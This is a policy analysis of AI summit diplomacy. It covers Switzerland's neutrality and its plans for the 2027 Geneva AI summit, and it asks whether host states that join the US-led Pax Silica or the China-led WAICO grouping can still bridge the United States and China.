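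A host does not have to be a large non-aligned state to get both the United States and China to sign a declaration. Britain, an American ally, did so in 2023 with a text that contained more about the dangers of AI. India's size probably did help with Washington, which was seeking its cooperation on trade and supply chains that same week and had good reason not to embarrass its host.

Sceptics point to the declaration's text. The United States could endorse it at the same summit where Kratsios rejected global governance, because it contained no proposal for it. Vague wording had also allowed the United States and the Soviet Union to welcome the memorandum that India helped to draft for the eight non-aligned states in 1962. The endorsers in Delhi had even less to argue about, since nobody was negotiating a treaty. Nothing the American or Chinese government has done since can be traced to the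 declaration. American and Chinese officials began their AI dialogue in New York in September without India.

The sceptics are more convincing on what the February 2026 summit achieved between the United States and China. India convened it successfully but did little to bridge the two powers. It had set out instead to connect rich and poor countries, and the small number of African endorsements is stronger evidence against its success in that aim than its membership of Pax Silica is.

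India's rivalry with China matters little for a summit of this kind, because governments do not have to trust the host to endorse a list of voluntary initiatives. It would matter a great deal in a confidential exchange about dangerous model failures, because Chinese officials would have to assume that India might pass what they said to Washington or use it to protect itself against China. Switzerland would be a better host for such an exchange, and the next summit in the series will take place in Geneva.

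## Switzerland and the Geneva meetings of 2026 and 2027

Geneva hosted the first United Nations Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July 2026, and the next AI summit will take place there on 21 and 22 June 2027. Switzerland has more experience as a go-between than Singapore, Britain or India. But its plans for the summit focus more on promoting Switzerland and Geneva than on the United States and China, and its neutrality will not by itself bring the two together.

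### What neutrality requires

Under the Hague Conventions, a neutral state may not take part in a war between other states, supply either side with weapons, or let either side use its territory. If it restricts private arms exports to one side, it must apply the same restrictions to the other. In return, both sides must respect its territory. Beyond these duties, a neutral government decides for itself how to keep its neutrality credible. The Swiss call this neutrality policy.

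In 2022 Switzerland refused to let Germany pass Swiss-made ammunition to Ukraine, because the law of neutrality covers weapons. But it adopted the European Union's sanctions on Russia four days after the full-scale invasion began. The law of neutrality does not forbid economic sanctions, and the Swiss government had concluded in a 1993 report that they were compatible with neutrality. Adopting the sanctions went further than Switzerland's response to the annexation of Crimea in 2014, when it only stopped people from using the country to get around EU sanctions.

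Swiss scholars disagree about whether this was wise. Thomas Cottier, an emeritus law professor at Bern, backed a 2024 manifesto for closer security cooperation with Europe and a neutrality that distinguishes an attacker from its victim. Pascal Lottaz, who studies neutrality at Kyoto University, has supported a popular initiative to write a stricter neutrality into the constitution, which would bar sanctions on countries at war unless the UN required them. Both sides in a war would find this stricter neutrality easier to accept, though it is harder to defend morally.

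### Good offices, before and after the sanctions

Swiss good offices take several forms. As a protecting power, Switzerland looks after one country's interests in another when the two have broken off relations. It held more than 200 such mandates during the Second World War, and began representing American interests in Iran in 1980. It also sometimes mediates, as it did in 2011 between Russia and Georgia over Russia's entry to the World Trade Organization.

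Switzerland most often provides a place to meet, as it did for several Cold War conferences and for the US–China AI talks of May 2024. Its Host State Act allows the government to grant international organisations and visiting delegations tax exemptions, protected premises and immunity from legal action. Most countries keep a permanent mission in Geneva because so many UN bodies are there, including the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), which runs the annual AI for Good summit.

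The sanctions kept Switzerland from taking on one mandate. Ukraine asked it to represent Ukrainian interests in Russia, but Moscow refused in August 2022, saying that Switzerland was no longer neutral. Russia still kept the Swiss mandates in its dispute with Georgia, and its negotiators met Ukrainian and American delegations in Geneva in February 2026. Moscow seems to have questioned Swiss neutrality when it wanted a reason to refuse, which fits the view that good offices depend on the parties' attitude.

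A Swiss conference on peace in Ukraine, held at the Bürgenstock resort in June 2024, is a more useful warning for AI. About 90 countries attended. Switzerland did not invite Russia, which had said it was not interested. China stayed away because it wanted a conference that both Russia and Ukraine accepted, not because of the sanctions. Less than a year later, China's vice-premier went to Geneva for trade talks with the Americans.

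Both powers can also put economic pressure on Switzerland, and neutrality law gives no protection against it. Switzerland has had a free trade agreement with China since 2014. The Trump administration put a 39% tariff on Swiss goods in August 2025 and agreed that November to cut it to 15%.

### The Global Dialogue of July 2026

The UN General Assembly created the Global Dialogue in August 2025, along with a scientific panel of 40 experts. The first meeting brought several thousand people from more than 170 countries to Geneva, according to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026).

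Albert Rösti, the Swiss minister responsible for communications, spoke for about 40 states in the Freedom Online Coalition, which promotes human rights online and which Switzerland chaired in 2026. He said AI should be firmly anchored in human rights and warned of arbitrary surveillance, disinformation and weakened institutions. China does not belong to the coalition, and its officials could easily have taken the remark about surveillance as criticism. A neutral state may hold such views, but they do not help it look equally distant from both camps.

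Singapore's Josephine Teo presented the Singapore Consensus at the Dialogue. The United States had criticised the Dialogue five months earlier, in Delhi, while China wanted the UN to lead on AI governance.

The General Assembly designed the Dialogue to end with a summary by its co-chairs, not a text for governments to sign. A summary can include American and Chinese views without either government accepting the other's. The turnout shows that most of the world wants a say on AI, but it doesn't show that the Geneva meeting brought the United States and China closer.

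### How Switzerland got the summit

The AI summits have no formal procedure for choosing a host, but in practice the current host has a large say in who hosts next. Rösti had expressed interest in hosting at Bletchley Park in 2023 and again in Paris, and Swiss officials had been in close contact with the Indian organisers since December 2024. The Swiss co-chaired working groups for the Delhi summit and planned a joint event with India at the World Economic Forum in Davos. Other countries were also competing to host the 2027 summit.

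These details come from UVEK and EDA's *Austragung eines KI-Gipfels in der Schweiz* (2026) ("Hosting an AI summit in Switzerland"), a set of 2025 planning papers by Rösti's department and the foreign ministry. The Federal Council, Switzerland's seven-member government, first backed the idea in June 2025. According to Swissinfo's *Switzerland to host 2027 world summit on artificial intelligence* (2026), President Guy Parmelin announced in New Delhi in February 2026 that Switzerland was ready to host, and called Geneva "the epicentre of multilateralism".

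The planning papers present Switzerland as a bridge-builder. They warn that the race between leading states could divide the world into spheres of influence, and they cite American chip export controls as one measure that may deepen the divide. Swiss officials had a direct interest in the subject because the Biden administration's chip rule of January 2025 had put Switzerland, like India, in the second tier of countries.

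Geneva's future is just as prominent in the papers. Officials feared that UN headquarters would move AI governance to New York, that Gulf states would attract international organisations away, and that American policy under Trump would shrink Geneva and other UN cities. A successful summit would help counter all three threats. Switzerland therefore has a material interest in the meeting, much as Singapore does, and the same temptation to call it a success whatever happens.

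Rösti has been open about the commercial aim. In September 2026 he said the most important goal was to show that Switzerland offers the best basis for investing in AI projects, according to Netzwoche's *Bundesrat Albert Rösti und Digitalswitzerland machen die Schweiz fit für den KI-Gipfel* (2026). La Télé's *Rösti veut que le sommet sur l’IA cadre le débat en Suisse* (2026) reports the same order, with international cooperation second. He was speaking to a business audience, which may explain the emphasis on investment.

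### The plan for June 2027

The Federal Council published its outline for the summit on 12 August (Federal Council, 2026). The motto is "Bridging Innovation and Trust", and the two priorities are AI as a driver of prosperity for all and the trustworthy, responsible and safe use of AI. The second priority puts safety back on the agenda after the Delhi declaration, which did not use the word "safety".

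The Swiss government appointed the physicist Fabiola Gianotti as its delegate, and her tasks include persuading senior people from other countries to take part. She is a plausible choice because she ran CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, from 2016 to 2025, and CERN has long brought together scientists from rival countries. But CERN ended its cooperation with Russia in 2024, so she also knows how politics can limit a scientific institution.

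UVEK and EDA planned a week of events with more than 10,000 participants around an invitation-only, two-day core summit. The catering budget allows for about 2,200 people at the core summit. Working groups would prepare declarations or agreements beforehand.

The departments invited ministers instead of heads of government mainly to save money, since security and protocol for presidents would have cost several million francs more. They also expected to save by holding the summit alongside AI for Good, which the ITU had scheduled for the same week.

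| Item | Swiss francs |
|---|---|
| Swiss budget, December 2025 draft | 5.4 million |
| Swiss estimate for the main event, August 2026 | about 6 million |
| French summit, Swiss estimate | about 11 million |
| British summit, Swiss estimate | about 43 million |

The draft budget sets aside 575,000 francs for communication and visibility, and 85,000 for the meetings of about five working groups. These figures exaggerate the imbalance because they leave out the salaries of civil servants, who do much of the work on substance. Still, the budget allows 75,000 francs for one meeting in Geneva per group, so most of the drafting will probably happen online. Working online saves money and avoids visa problems, but it gives American and Chinese experts few chances to talk privately.

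Partners and sponsors were to cover a gap of about 2 million francs. By December 2025, the departments had pledges of 2.5 million francs from cantons, companies, foundations and universities. *Geneva AI Summit Scheduled for June 21 and 22, 2027*, from the business association digitalswitzerland, describes the association's role as an official partner, which includes a large side event and an action plan for AI in Switzerland.

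The Federal Council says that sponsors will not influence the summit's direction, official agenda or political outcomes. However, the 2025 offer to sponsors lets anyone who pays 250,000 francs or more provide a speaker for a session of the official programme. A delegation that sees its rival's companies on stage may think they control the agenda, even though a panel seat does not give them that control. Sponsors must have a sufficient link to Switzerland, a condition that large American companies with Swiss offices could meet.

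Neither the 2025 papers nor the August outline explains how Switzerland will approach Washington and Beijing, or how senior it hopes their representatives will be. Both governments sent officials to the Bletchley, Paris and Delhi summits, so the organisers may assume they will come. But the Bürgenstock conference gave Switzerland reason to consult Beijing early about who else is invited.

### Pressure for a stronger result

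Swiss members of parliament want more than the government has offered. Schurter (2026) reports in *Bundesrat Rösti will schwache KI-Regulierung* ("Federal Councillor Rösti wants weak AI regulation") that by October, members from every parliamentary group were asking the government to put global AI risks at the centre of the summit.

According to Inside IT's *Bundesrat lehnt ersten Vorstoss zum KI-Gipfel ab* (2026), the Swiss government opposes a motion by Linda de Ventura, a Social Democrat, and 14 others that would use the summit to start work on a legally binding agreement to control severe risks from the most powerful AI. The government supports another motion, from members of all parliamentary groups, that asks for higher ambitions and the funding to meet them.

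Opposing the treaty motion probably makes it easier for the United States to attend, since Kratsios rejected global governance outright in Delhi. It also makes an empty declaration more likely. Gerhard Andrey, a Green member of parliament who backs the all-party motion, fears a summit that produces only a group photo. In *Parldigi direkt*, Andrey (2026) wants an international basis for dealing with extreme risks, like those for nuclear energy and large banks. He also wants independent tests of AI models, which developers now mostly test themselves.

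Andrey suggests that the National Test Institute for Cybersecurity could do for AI what a federal laboratory in Spiez does for chemical and biological hazards. This is the most promising Swiss idea for bridging the United States and China, because it would give Switzerland test results of its own. But the institute would need access to American and Chinese models, and it could hardly build a reputation for testing them by June 2027.

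Switzerland already has people who can draft international agreements on AI. Its AI ambassador, Thomas Schneider, chaired the Council of Europe committee that negotiated a convention on AI, human rights and democracy. In *AI regulation* (2025), the Federal Council said it intended to ratify the convention. The negotiations are evidence of Swiss skill, but weaker evidence that China trusts Switzerland, because China did not take part.

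### Is the summit too broad?

Critics argue that large summits leave the main powers little time for each other. If 170 countries each spoke for three minutes, the speeches would take eight and a half hours, and the United States and China would speak for a total of six minutes. A text that so many governments must accept also tends to omit whatever the two powers disagree about, as the Delhi declaration did.

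Switzerland argues for broad participation because AI affects everyone. Rösti told the Global Dialogue that Switzerland wanted to use the summit to ask how all countries, including developing ones, can take part in AI. UVEK and EDA add that the unequal distribution of computing power and data threatens to widen existing gaps between countries. They would use the wider meetings to collect ideas and pass them to the ministers at the smaller core summit.

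This is a good argument for inviting many countries, but it does not show that inviting them would help the two rivals. Even 2,200 people are far too many for a frank exchange about a dangerous model failure. A better argument is that a large summit gives two governments an excuse to be in the same city, where they can meet in private, as Biden and Xi did in Lima in 2024, without either having to ask for a special meeting. The Geneva summit's breadth need not be harmful if Switzerland also offers the two delegations a closed room and enough time to use it. The published plans do not mention such an offer, although a discreet host would probably not announce one.

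### What to look for

Six months before the summit, outsiders can judge its aims, budget and format. By the spring they should also know the agenda, who leads the working groups and whether the groups include Chinese and American experts. They can't yet judge whether the summit will change anything between China and the United States.

The signs below use earlier summits as a baseline, because repeating what Britain or India achieved would not show that Switzerland adds anything.

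| Sign | For Switzerland as a bridge | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Level of both delegations | Both send ministers, or officials who run the US–China incident channel | One stays away, or sends only its local ambassador |
| A text both accept | It names specific dangers and sets out shared tests or definitions | It leaves out risk, or one power refuses it |
| Work that continues | Both assign staff and money to a joint task, and still do so a year later | The working groups dissolve after the summit |

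Delegates' rank can be misleading, since a vice-minister who handles AI incidents every week may be more useful than a minister who reads out a speech and leaves. It would also be a good sign if both governments described a private meeting in Geneva in similar words, which they did not do after their 2024 talks there.

Good attendance and a mild text would be weak evidence that Switzerland can bridge the rival blocs if Trump and Xi are still exchanging visits in June, but much stronger evidence if direct US–China talks have stopped.

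## Which states joined the American and Chinese AI groupings

Of the four main hosts, Singapore, Britain and India have signed the declaration of Pax Silica, the American-led coalition, and none is known to have joined WAICO, the Chinese-led organisation. None of the three signatories has visibly lost its role as a host. But only Singapore has held a new meeting of American and Chinese AI scientists since signing, and Pax Silica has so far required very little of its members.

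### What a signature on Pax Silica commits a state to

Seven countries signed the Pax Silica Declaration in Washington on 12 December 2025. Singapore's digital ministry, MDDI (2025), lists them as Australia, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. The Netherlands and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) took part in the summit but did not sign that day.

NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential* reproduces the text, which is mostly a list of intentions. The signatories want to cooperate on every part of the AI supply chain, from minerals and energy to chips and models. They also intend to work together on screening investments and coordinate how they enforce their own rules on sensitive technology. They want data centres and networks free from control by "countries or entities of concern". The text names no country, but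 it was plainly written with China in mind. In return, the signatories will "endeavor to provide" trusted partners with access to the full range of AI technology.

According to the Carnegie Endowment, some commentators called this group a club whose members could control chokepoints in the chip supply chain, but the State Department always presented it as more about AI than chips.

A government can sign the declaration without changing its laws. Singapore calls it non-binding. In a 2026 paper on an American invitation to join, the Lithuanian government stressed that the declaration was not a treaty and would create no rights or obligations under international or national law.

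The wording also seems to be negotiable. The Lithuanian government's website carries a milder text, headed simply *Pax Silica Declaration*.

| Subject | December 2025 text | Text on the Lithuanian site |
|---|---|---|
| Dependence on suppliers | "Coercive dependencies" | "Excessive dependencies" |
| Protecting technology | From control by "countries or entities of concern" | From undue control, with no mention of countries |
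| Networks and data centres | "Only trusted" ones | "Trusted" ones |
| Unfair competition | "State-backed overcapacity" | "Overcapacity" |
| President Trump | Recalls his call for a new economic diplomacy | Leaves him out |

It is unclear which governments signed which version. If Washington offered the milder version, it was willing to drop the phrases most likely to offend Beijing in order to gain members. A state that hosts Chinese guests would find that version easier to defend.

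### From seven members to twenty-five

India became the tenth signatory of the Pax Silica declaration in February 2026. Ten more countries joined in a single week in June, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026), and the total reached 24. The European Commission signed for the EU that week, according to its *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026). The latest published total is 25 signatories by August, from *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026), a timeline by the Washington think tank ITIF. Others may have joined since then.

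At a "Founders Retreat" on 15 November, a smaller group of ten governments went further and signed the San Francisco Declaration on protecting AI technology and infrastructure. *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026) describes it as an effort against the unauthorised transfer or misuse of technology. The signatories were the original seven members plus India, Qatar and the UAE. These were probably the first ten members, since India had been the tenth to join, so the absence of the others does not mean that they refused to sign.

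The ten signatories planned working groups on innovation policy, AI adoption, supply chains, secure industrial hubs and technology security. According to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026), the declaration imposes no immediate trade restrictions.

The announced funding is uncertain, and a government that joined Pax Silica for the money could not yet count on receiving any. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) reports that the State Department said in March that it intended to put $250 million of foreign assistance into a Pax Silica fund, but that public records do not show how much Congress has approved or officials have spent. In August the department invited bids for a $50 million system to check cargo with AI, starting in Panama. The public listing gave the programme's estimated total funding as $0, though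 this may be a clerical error.

### WAICO, a treaty organisation

WAICO has a firmer legal basis, a founding agreement that 29 countries signed in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. China's premier, Li Qiang, had proposed the organisation in July 2025. *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026) lists Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela among the founders, along with 10 African and 12 Asian countries. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, attended the ceremony, which helped China present the organisation as open to the world.

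The Chinese grouping had 38 members by 19 August, the latest count available, according to the South China Morning Post, cited in *China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* (Stanciuc, 2026).

Xinhua says WAICO's purpose is to promote international cooperation and global governance so that AI is "beneficial, safe and fair". Its account of the agreement mentions no specific duties for members, such as using Chinese models or following Chinese technical standards. States that join an intergovernmental organisation usually have to ratify its treaty and pay towards its budget. Pax Silica formally requires less, but its members may face more pressure in practice because the United States wants its partners to coordinate export controls.

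The two groupings also serve different purposes. *WAICO confronts Pax Silica*, a newspaper commentary (Shkurti Özdemir, 2026), argues that they recruit from "different levels of the same supply chain" rather than from rival ideological camps. Japan and South Korea make chips and components that the United States needs, whereas many of WAICO's members mainly want affordable AI. This difference explains much of the pattern of membership, but politics matters too. Russia, Belarus, Cuba and Venezuela were never likely to join an American coalition, whatever they produced.

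Few countries have had to choose between the two groupings. If Pax Silica has 25 members and WAICO has 38, with one in both, about 130 of the UN's 193 member states have signed neither in their own name. The overlap would be small even by chance. If 25 countries had signed one text at random and 29 the other, about four would have signed both.

### The draft letter on choosing sides

According to *Pax Silica* (Stanciuc, 2026), the story of an American ultimatum comes from a Reuters report by Michael Martina on 14 August 2026, which relied on a US official and an undated internal draft of a letter. The State Department had addressed the letter to the 35 governments that signed its AI Opportunity Statement in June, and meant to tell them that they could not belong to both the American and Chinese groupings.

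The Jerusalem Post's *US to warn partners they cannot join AI coalition*, which carries the Reuters report, quotes the main passages. "To be part of everything is to be part of nothing," the department's officials wrote. They said signing the Pax Silica Declaration was "not merely a membership subscription, but a commitment", and urged governments to "choose deliberately". They said a country could not sign it and also belong to "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". They did not name China.

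That last phrase is open to dispute. A government could reply that an organisation for AI cooperation does not duplicate a coalition on supply chains, and that a non-binding declaration creates few expectations that membership elsewhere could conflict with. But Washington would still decide whom to exclude. At most 25 of the 35 governments can have been in Pax Silica in August, so the threat of losing membership would have meant little to at least ten of them. For those governments, the letter would have been a condition for joining later.

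The draft marked a change of tone from June, when Jacob Helberg, the US official in charge of Pax Silica, called the grouping "very flexible" and "a two-way street", according to IANS's *AI security* (2026). Kazakhstan joined WAICO three weeks later.

Reuters could not determine when the United States intended to send the letter, or whether officials would change it first. The State Department would not comment on "purportedly leaked internal documents". It is still not publicly known whether the letter was sent. Governments could read about the threat in the press either way, but the United States could abandon an unsent draft more easily than a formal demand.

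A government thinking of joining both groupings has to judge how likely Washington is to carry out the threat. If a Pax Silica member values that grouping at 10 and WAICO at 2, joining WAICO is worthwhile only if the chance of expulsion from Pax Silica is below 20%. A host would also have to consider any damage to its meetings. Even an unsent letter could deter some governments by making expulsion seem more likely.

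### China's case against choosing

China's embassy in Washington told Reuters that it opposed politicising trade and technology, and that such moves "will only stifle global AI advances". Science and Technology Daily's *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), a commentary in a Chinese state newspaper, calls the ten signatories an "exclusive small circle" and argues that excluding China would raise costs, slow innovation and deprive the signatories' own companies of customers. It reasons that software developers build on each other's open work, hardware makers depend on suppliers in many countries, and AI products need varied markets.

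China also made a legal and political argument in July, when it presented a paper at the United Nations on "digital sovereignty", the principle that every country may choose its own path in digital technology. An American demand that countries choose between the groupings would violate that principle.

The economic argument has some merit, since American companies lose sales when their government restricts exports. But China does not always practise the openness it recommends. It used its near-monopolies over critical minerals to retaliate during the tariff war, and Reuters reports that Beijing is considering limits on foreign access to some of its leading AI models. Freedom to join both groupings also suits China because many of the richest potential members had already signed with Washington when WAICO opened.

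### What each side can withhold

The clearest example of American leverage came on 12 June 2026, when the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. Access returned on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026).

The order worried Singapore, although it had been a member of Pax Silica from the start. Kenneth Tiong, an opposition member of parliament, asked how the government would secure access to such models against further American restrictions. The digital minister, Josephine Teo, replied that the most advanced models were helpful for some purposes, such as research and cybersecurity, but made up a small part of demand (Workers' Party, *Written Answers to WP's Oral Questions and Written Questions*, 2026). She said access to them would continue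 to depend on "export controls and geopolitics" as well as commerce, so Singapore would use several providers.

Teo's answer is reassuring for most businesses in Singapore, which can manage with an older model, but less so for Singapore as a host of AI safety meetings. A testing institute needs the newest models because nobody has measured their dangers yet. Theory suggests that a host is more useful when it has its own test results. Washington could stop Singapore from producing them for American models, and China could do the same for Chinese models if it restricted foreign access to them.

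The June order also shows that the declaration's promise of access offers little assurance in an emergency. The signatories had agreed only to "endeavor" to share technology, and neither Tiong nor Teo suggested that membership had exempted Singapore.

China's strongest source of leverage is its mineral supply. It also has capable open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. These models appeal to governments worried about another American order because they are hard to withdraw once downloaded. That also means China can threaten to withhold only future versions.

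### Where the hosts stand

The table compares the four hosts with four other states.

| State | Role | Pax Silica | WAICO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Host of scientific meetings, 2025 and 2026 | Signed December 2025 | Invited, undecided in September 2026 |
| United Kingdom | Host of the 2023 summit, G20 chair in 2027 | Signed December 2025 | None reported |
| India | Host of the 2026 summit | Signed February 2026 | Not a founder |
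| Switzerland | Host of the 2027 summit | None reported | None reported |
| Kazakhstan | Comparison | Joined June 2026 | Founder, July 2026 |
| Indonesia | Comparison | None reported | Founder, July 2026 |
| Chile | Comparison | None reported | None reported |
| UAE | Comparison | Attended the launch, signed later | None reported |

News reports name only some members of each grouping, so "none reported" does not mean that a state has not joined. The evidence of non-membership is weakest for Chile and Switzerland. The European Commission's signature does not cover Switzerland, which is outside the EU. Reuters reported in August that only Kazakhstan was known to have joined both groupings, which is some evidence that the other states that had joined one had not joined the other.

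### Singapore's two invitations

Singapore joined Pax Silica quietly. It sent a senior civil servant, Chng Kai Fong, to Washington and described the declaration as a commitment to prosperity, technological progress and economic security. At the ceremony, Chng spoke of using AI "for the Public Good". The government's statement did not mention China or "countries of concern".

In January 2026 a member of parliament, Louis Chua, asked what Singapore was contributing, which companies were involved and how the government would measure success. MDDI (2026) replied that participants at the summit had discussed opportunities in fields such as advanced manufacturing and AI infrastructure, but it listed no contributions, companies or targets. Either the ministry had little to report after a month or it preferred not to report it. Both would suit a government that wanted the benefits of joining without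 appearing to take sides.

WAICO then invited Singapore too. On 9 September, less than four weeks after the report of the American letter, the ministry told parliament that it would consider the invitation "alongside our broader engagements with China" and other AI initiatives. ASEAN had no position on either grouping. In the same reply, MDDI (2026) argued that the two groupings should not be compared one to one because they arise at different times and serve different purposes. It noted that Singapore has a cyber dialogue with the United States and a digital policy dialogue with China, and is represented on a new UN-backed AI commission with members from both countries.

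This answer is consistent with Singapore's long-standing policy, but it avoids the issue, because the American draft rejects the idea that a country can judge each initiative separately. If the United States enforced that position, Singapore could lose its place in Pax Silica by joining WAICO, or disappoint China by refusing. As long as both sides are willing to wait, delay harms Singapore less than joining or refusing would.

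Singapore cannot easily justify its position by saying that it is following its ASEAN neighbours, because they are already moving in different directions. Indonesia and Laos are founding members of WAICO, while Helberg has announced an economic security zone in the Philippines as a Pax Silica project.

Singapore's government told parliament that it would consider China's invitation to join WAICO, and it has not announced a decision. It then signed the San Francisco Declaration in November, which moved it formally closer to the United States. Singapore could still join WAICO, but joining both would now be harder to explain to Washington.

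### Kazakhstan joins both

Kazakhstan, which has large reserves of minerals that chipmakers need, signed the Pax Silica Declaration in June 2026. The State Department celebrated it as the first member from Central Asia. A few weeks later, Kazakhstan signed the WAICO agreement in Shanghai. Reuters reported that this caused alarm in Washington. The Kazakh embassy did not respond to a request for comment.

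Kazakhstan probably took a smaller risk than Singapore would. When it joined WAICO, American officials were still describing Pax Silica as flexible, and no report of the letter had appeared. Kazakhstan also has minerals that the United States wants. Expelling it would punish Kazakhstan but also leave those minerals more available to China, which the coalition was meant to prevent. Singapore has no minerals to bargain with, although its port and chip industry give it some leverage.

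If Washington lets Kazakhstan stay in both groupings, other governments will conclude that its threat is weak, at least for countries with something to sell. But they would learn little about whether a country that hosts meetings between American and Chinese AI scientists could lose that role, because Kazakhstan does not organise such meetings.

### Has joining a side cost anyone a hosting role?

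No host is known to have lost its role after joining one of the groupings. Singapore has come closest to testing this. It joined Pax Silica in December 2025 and held its second scientific meeting in May 2026. Chinese participation grew between the first meeting and the second, while American participation shrank. Other things also changed between the meetings, but these shifts are the opposite of what one would expect if Beijing had wanted to punish Singapore or if membership decided who came.

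Beijing's invitation to Singapore to join WAICO supports the same conclusion, because Chinese officials knew that Singapore had helped found the American coalition and still wanted it as a member.

The other hosts provide less evidence. India signed after Chinese officials had arrived in New Delhi for its summit, so they could hardly have stayed away in protest. China endorsed the summit's declaration the next day. China received Britain's prime minister in Beijing a month after Britain signed, but the visit was mostly about trade. Britain has not yet tried to broker an AI agreement as a member of Pax Silica. Its G20 presidency in 2027 will be the first real test.

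Switzerland, which apparently joined neither grouping, will host the next summit. This does not show that states benefit from staying out, because Switzerland first expressed interest in hosting in 2023, before either grouping existed, and India had joined Pax Silica by the end of the summit it hosted.

One meeting held five months after a signature is a very small sample. If joining a bloc ended a state's hosting role half the time, Singapore would still have had an even chance of keeping its role. Governments also choose whether to sign, so the sample is self-selected. Singapore may have joined because it expected Beijing not to mind. If so, a host that Beijing trusted less might fare worse.

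Above all, the obligations have been mild. The declaration changed none of Singapore's laws, so it gave Chinese scientists little reason to avoid the country. They might have more reason if membership came to involve enforcement. The Panama cargo system, for example, would combine shipping records and customs declarations to identify suspicious cargo, and American officials say the money for it could also pay for expanding it to other countries. If Singapore, which has one of the world's busiest ports, adopted the system and began stopping shipments to Chinese AI companies, those companies might not want to send engineers to a meeting run by a Singaporean government agency.

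Three hosts have joined the American side and China has tolerated it, but none has joined the Chinese side, so it is not known whether the United States would be as tolerant. The draft letter suggests that it would not. The United States could exclude the host from Pax Silica, limit its access to American models, or discourage American companies from attending its meetings. Discouraging attendance would most directly damage the host's role as a bridge.
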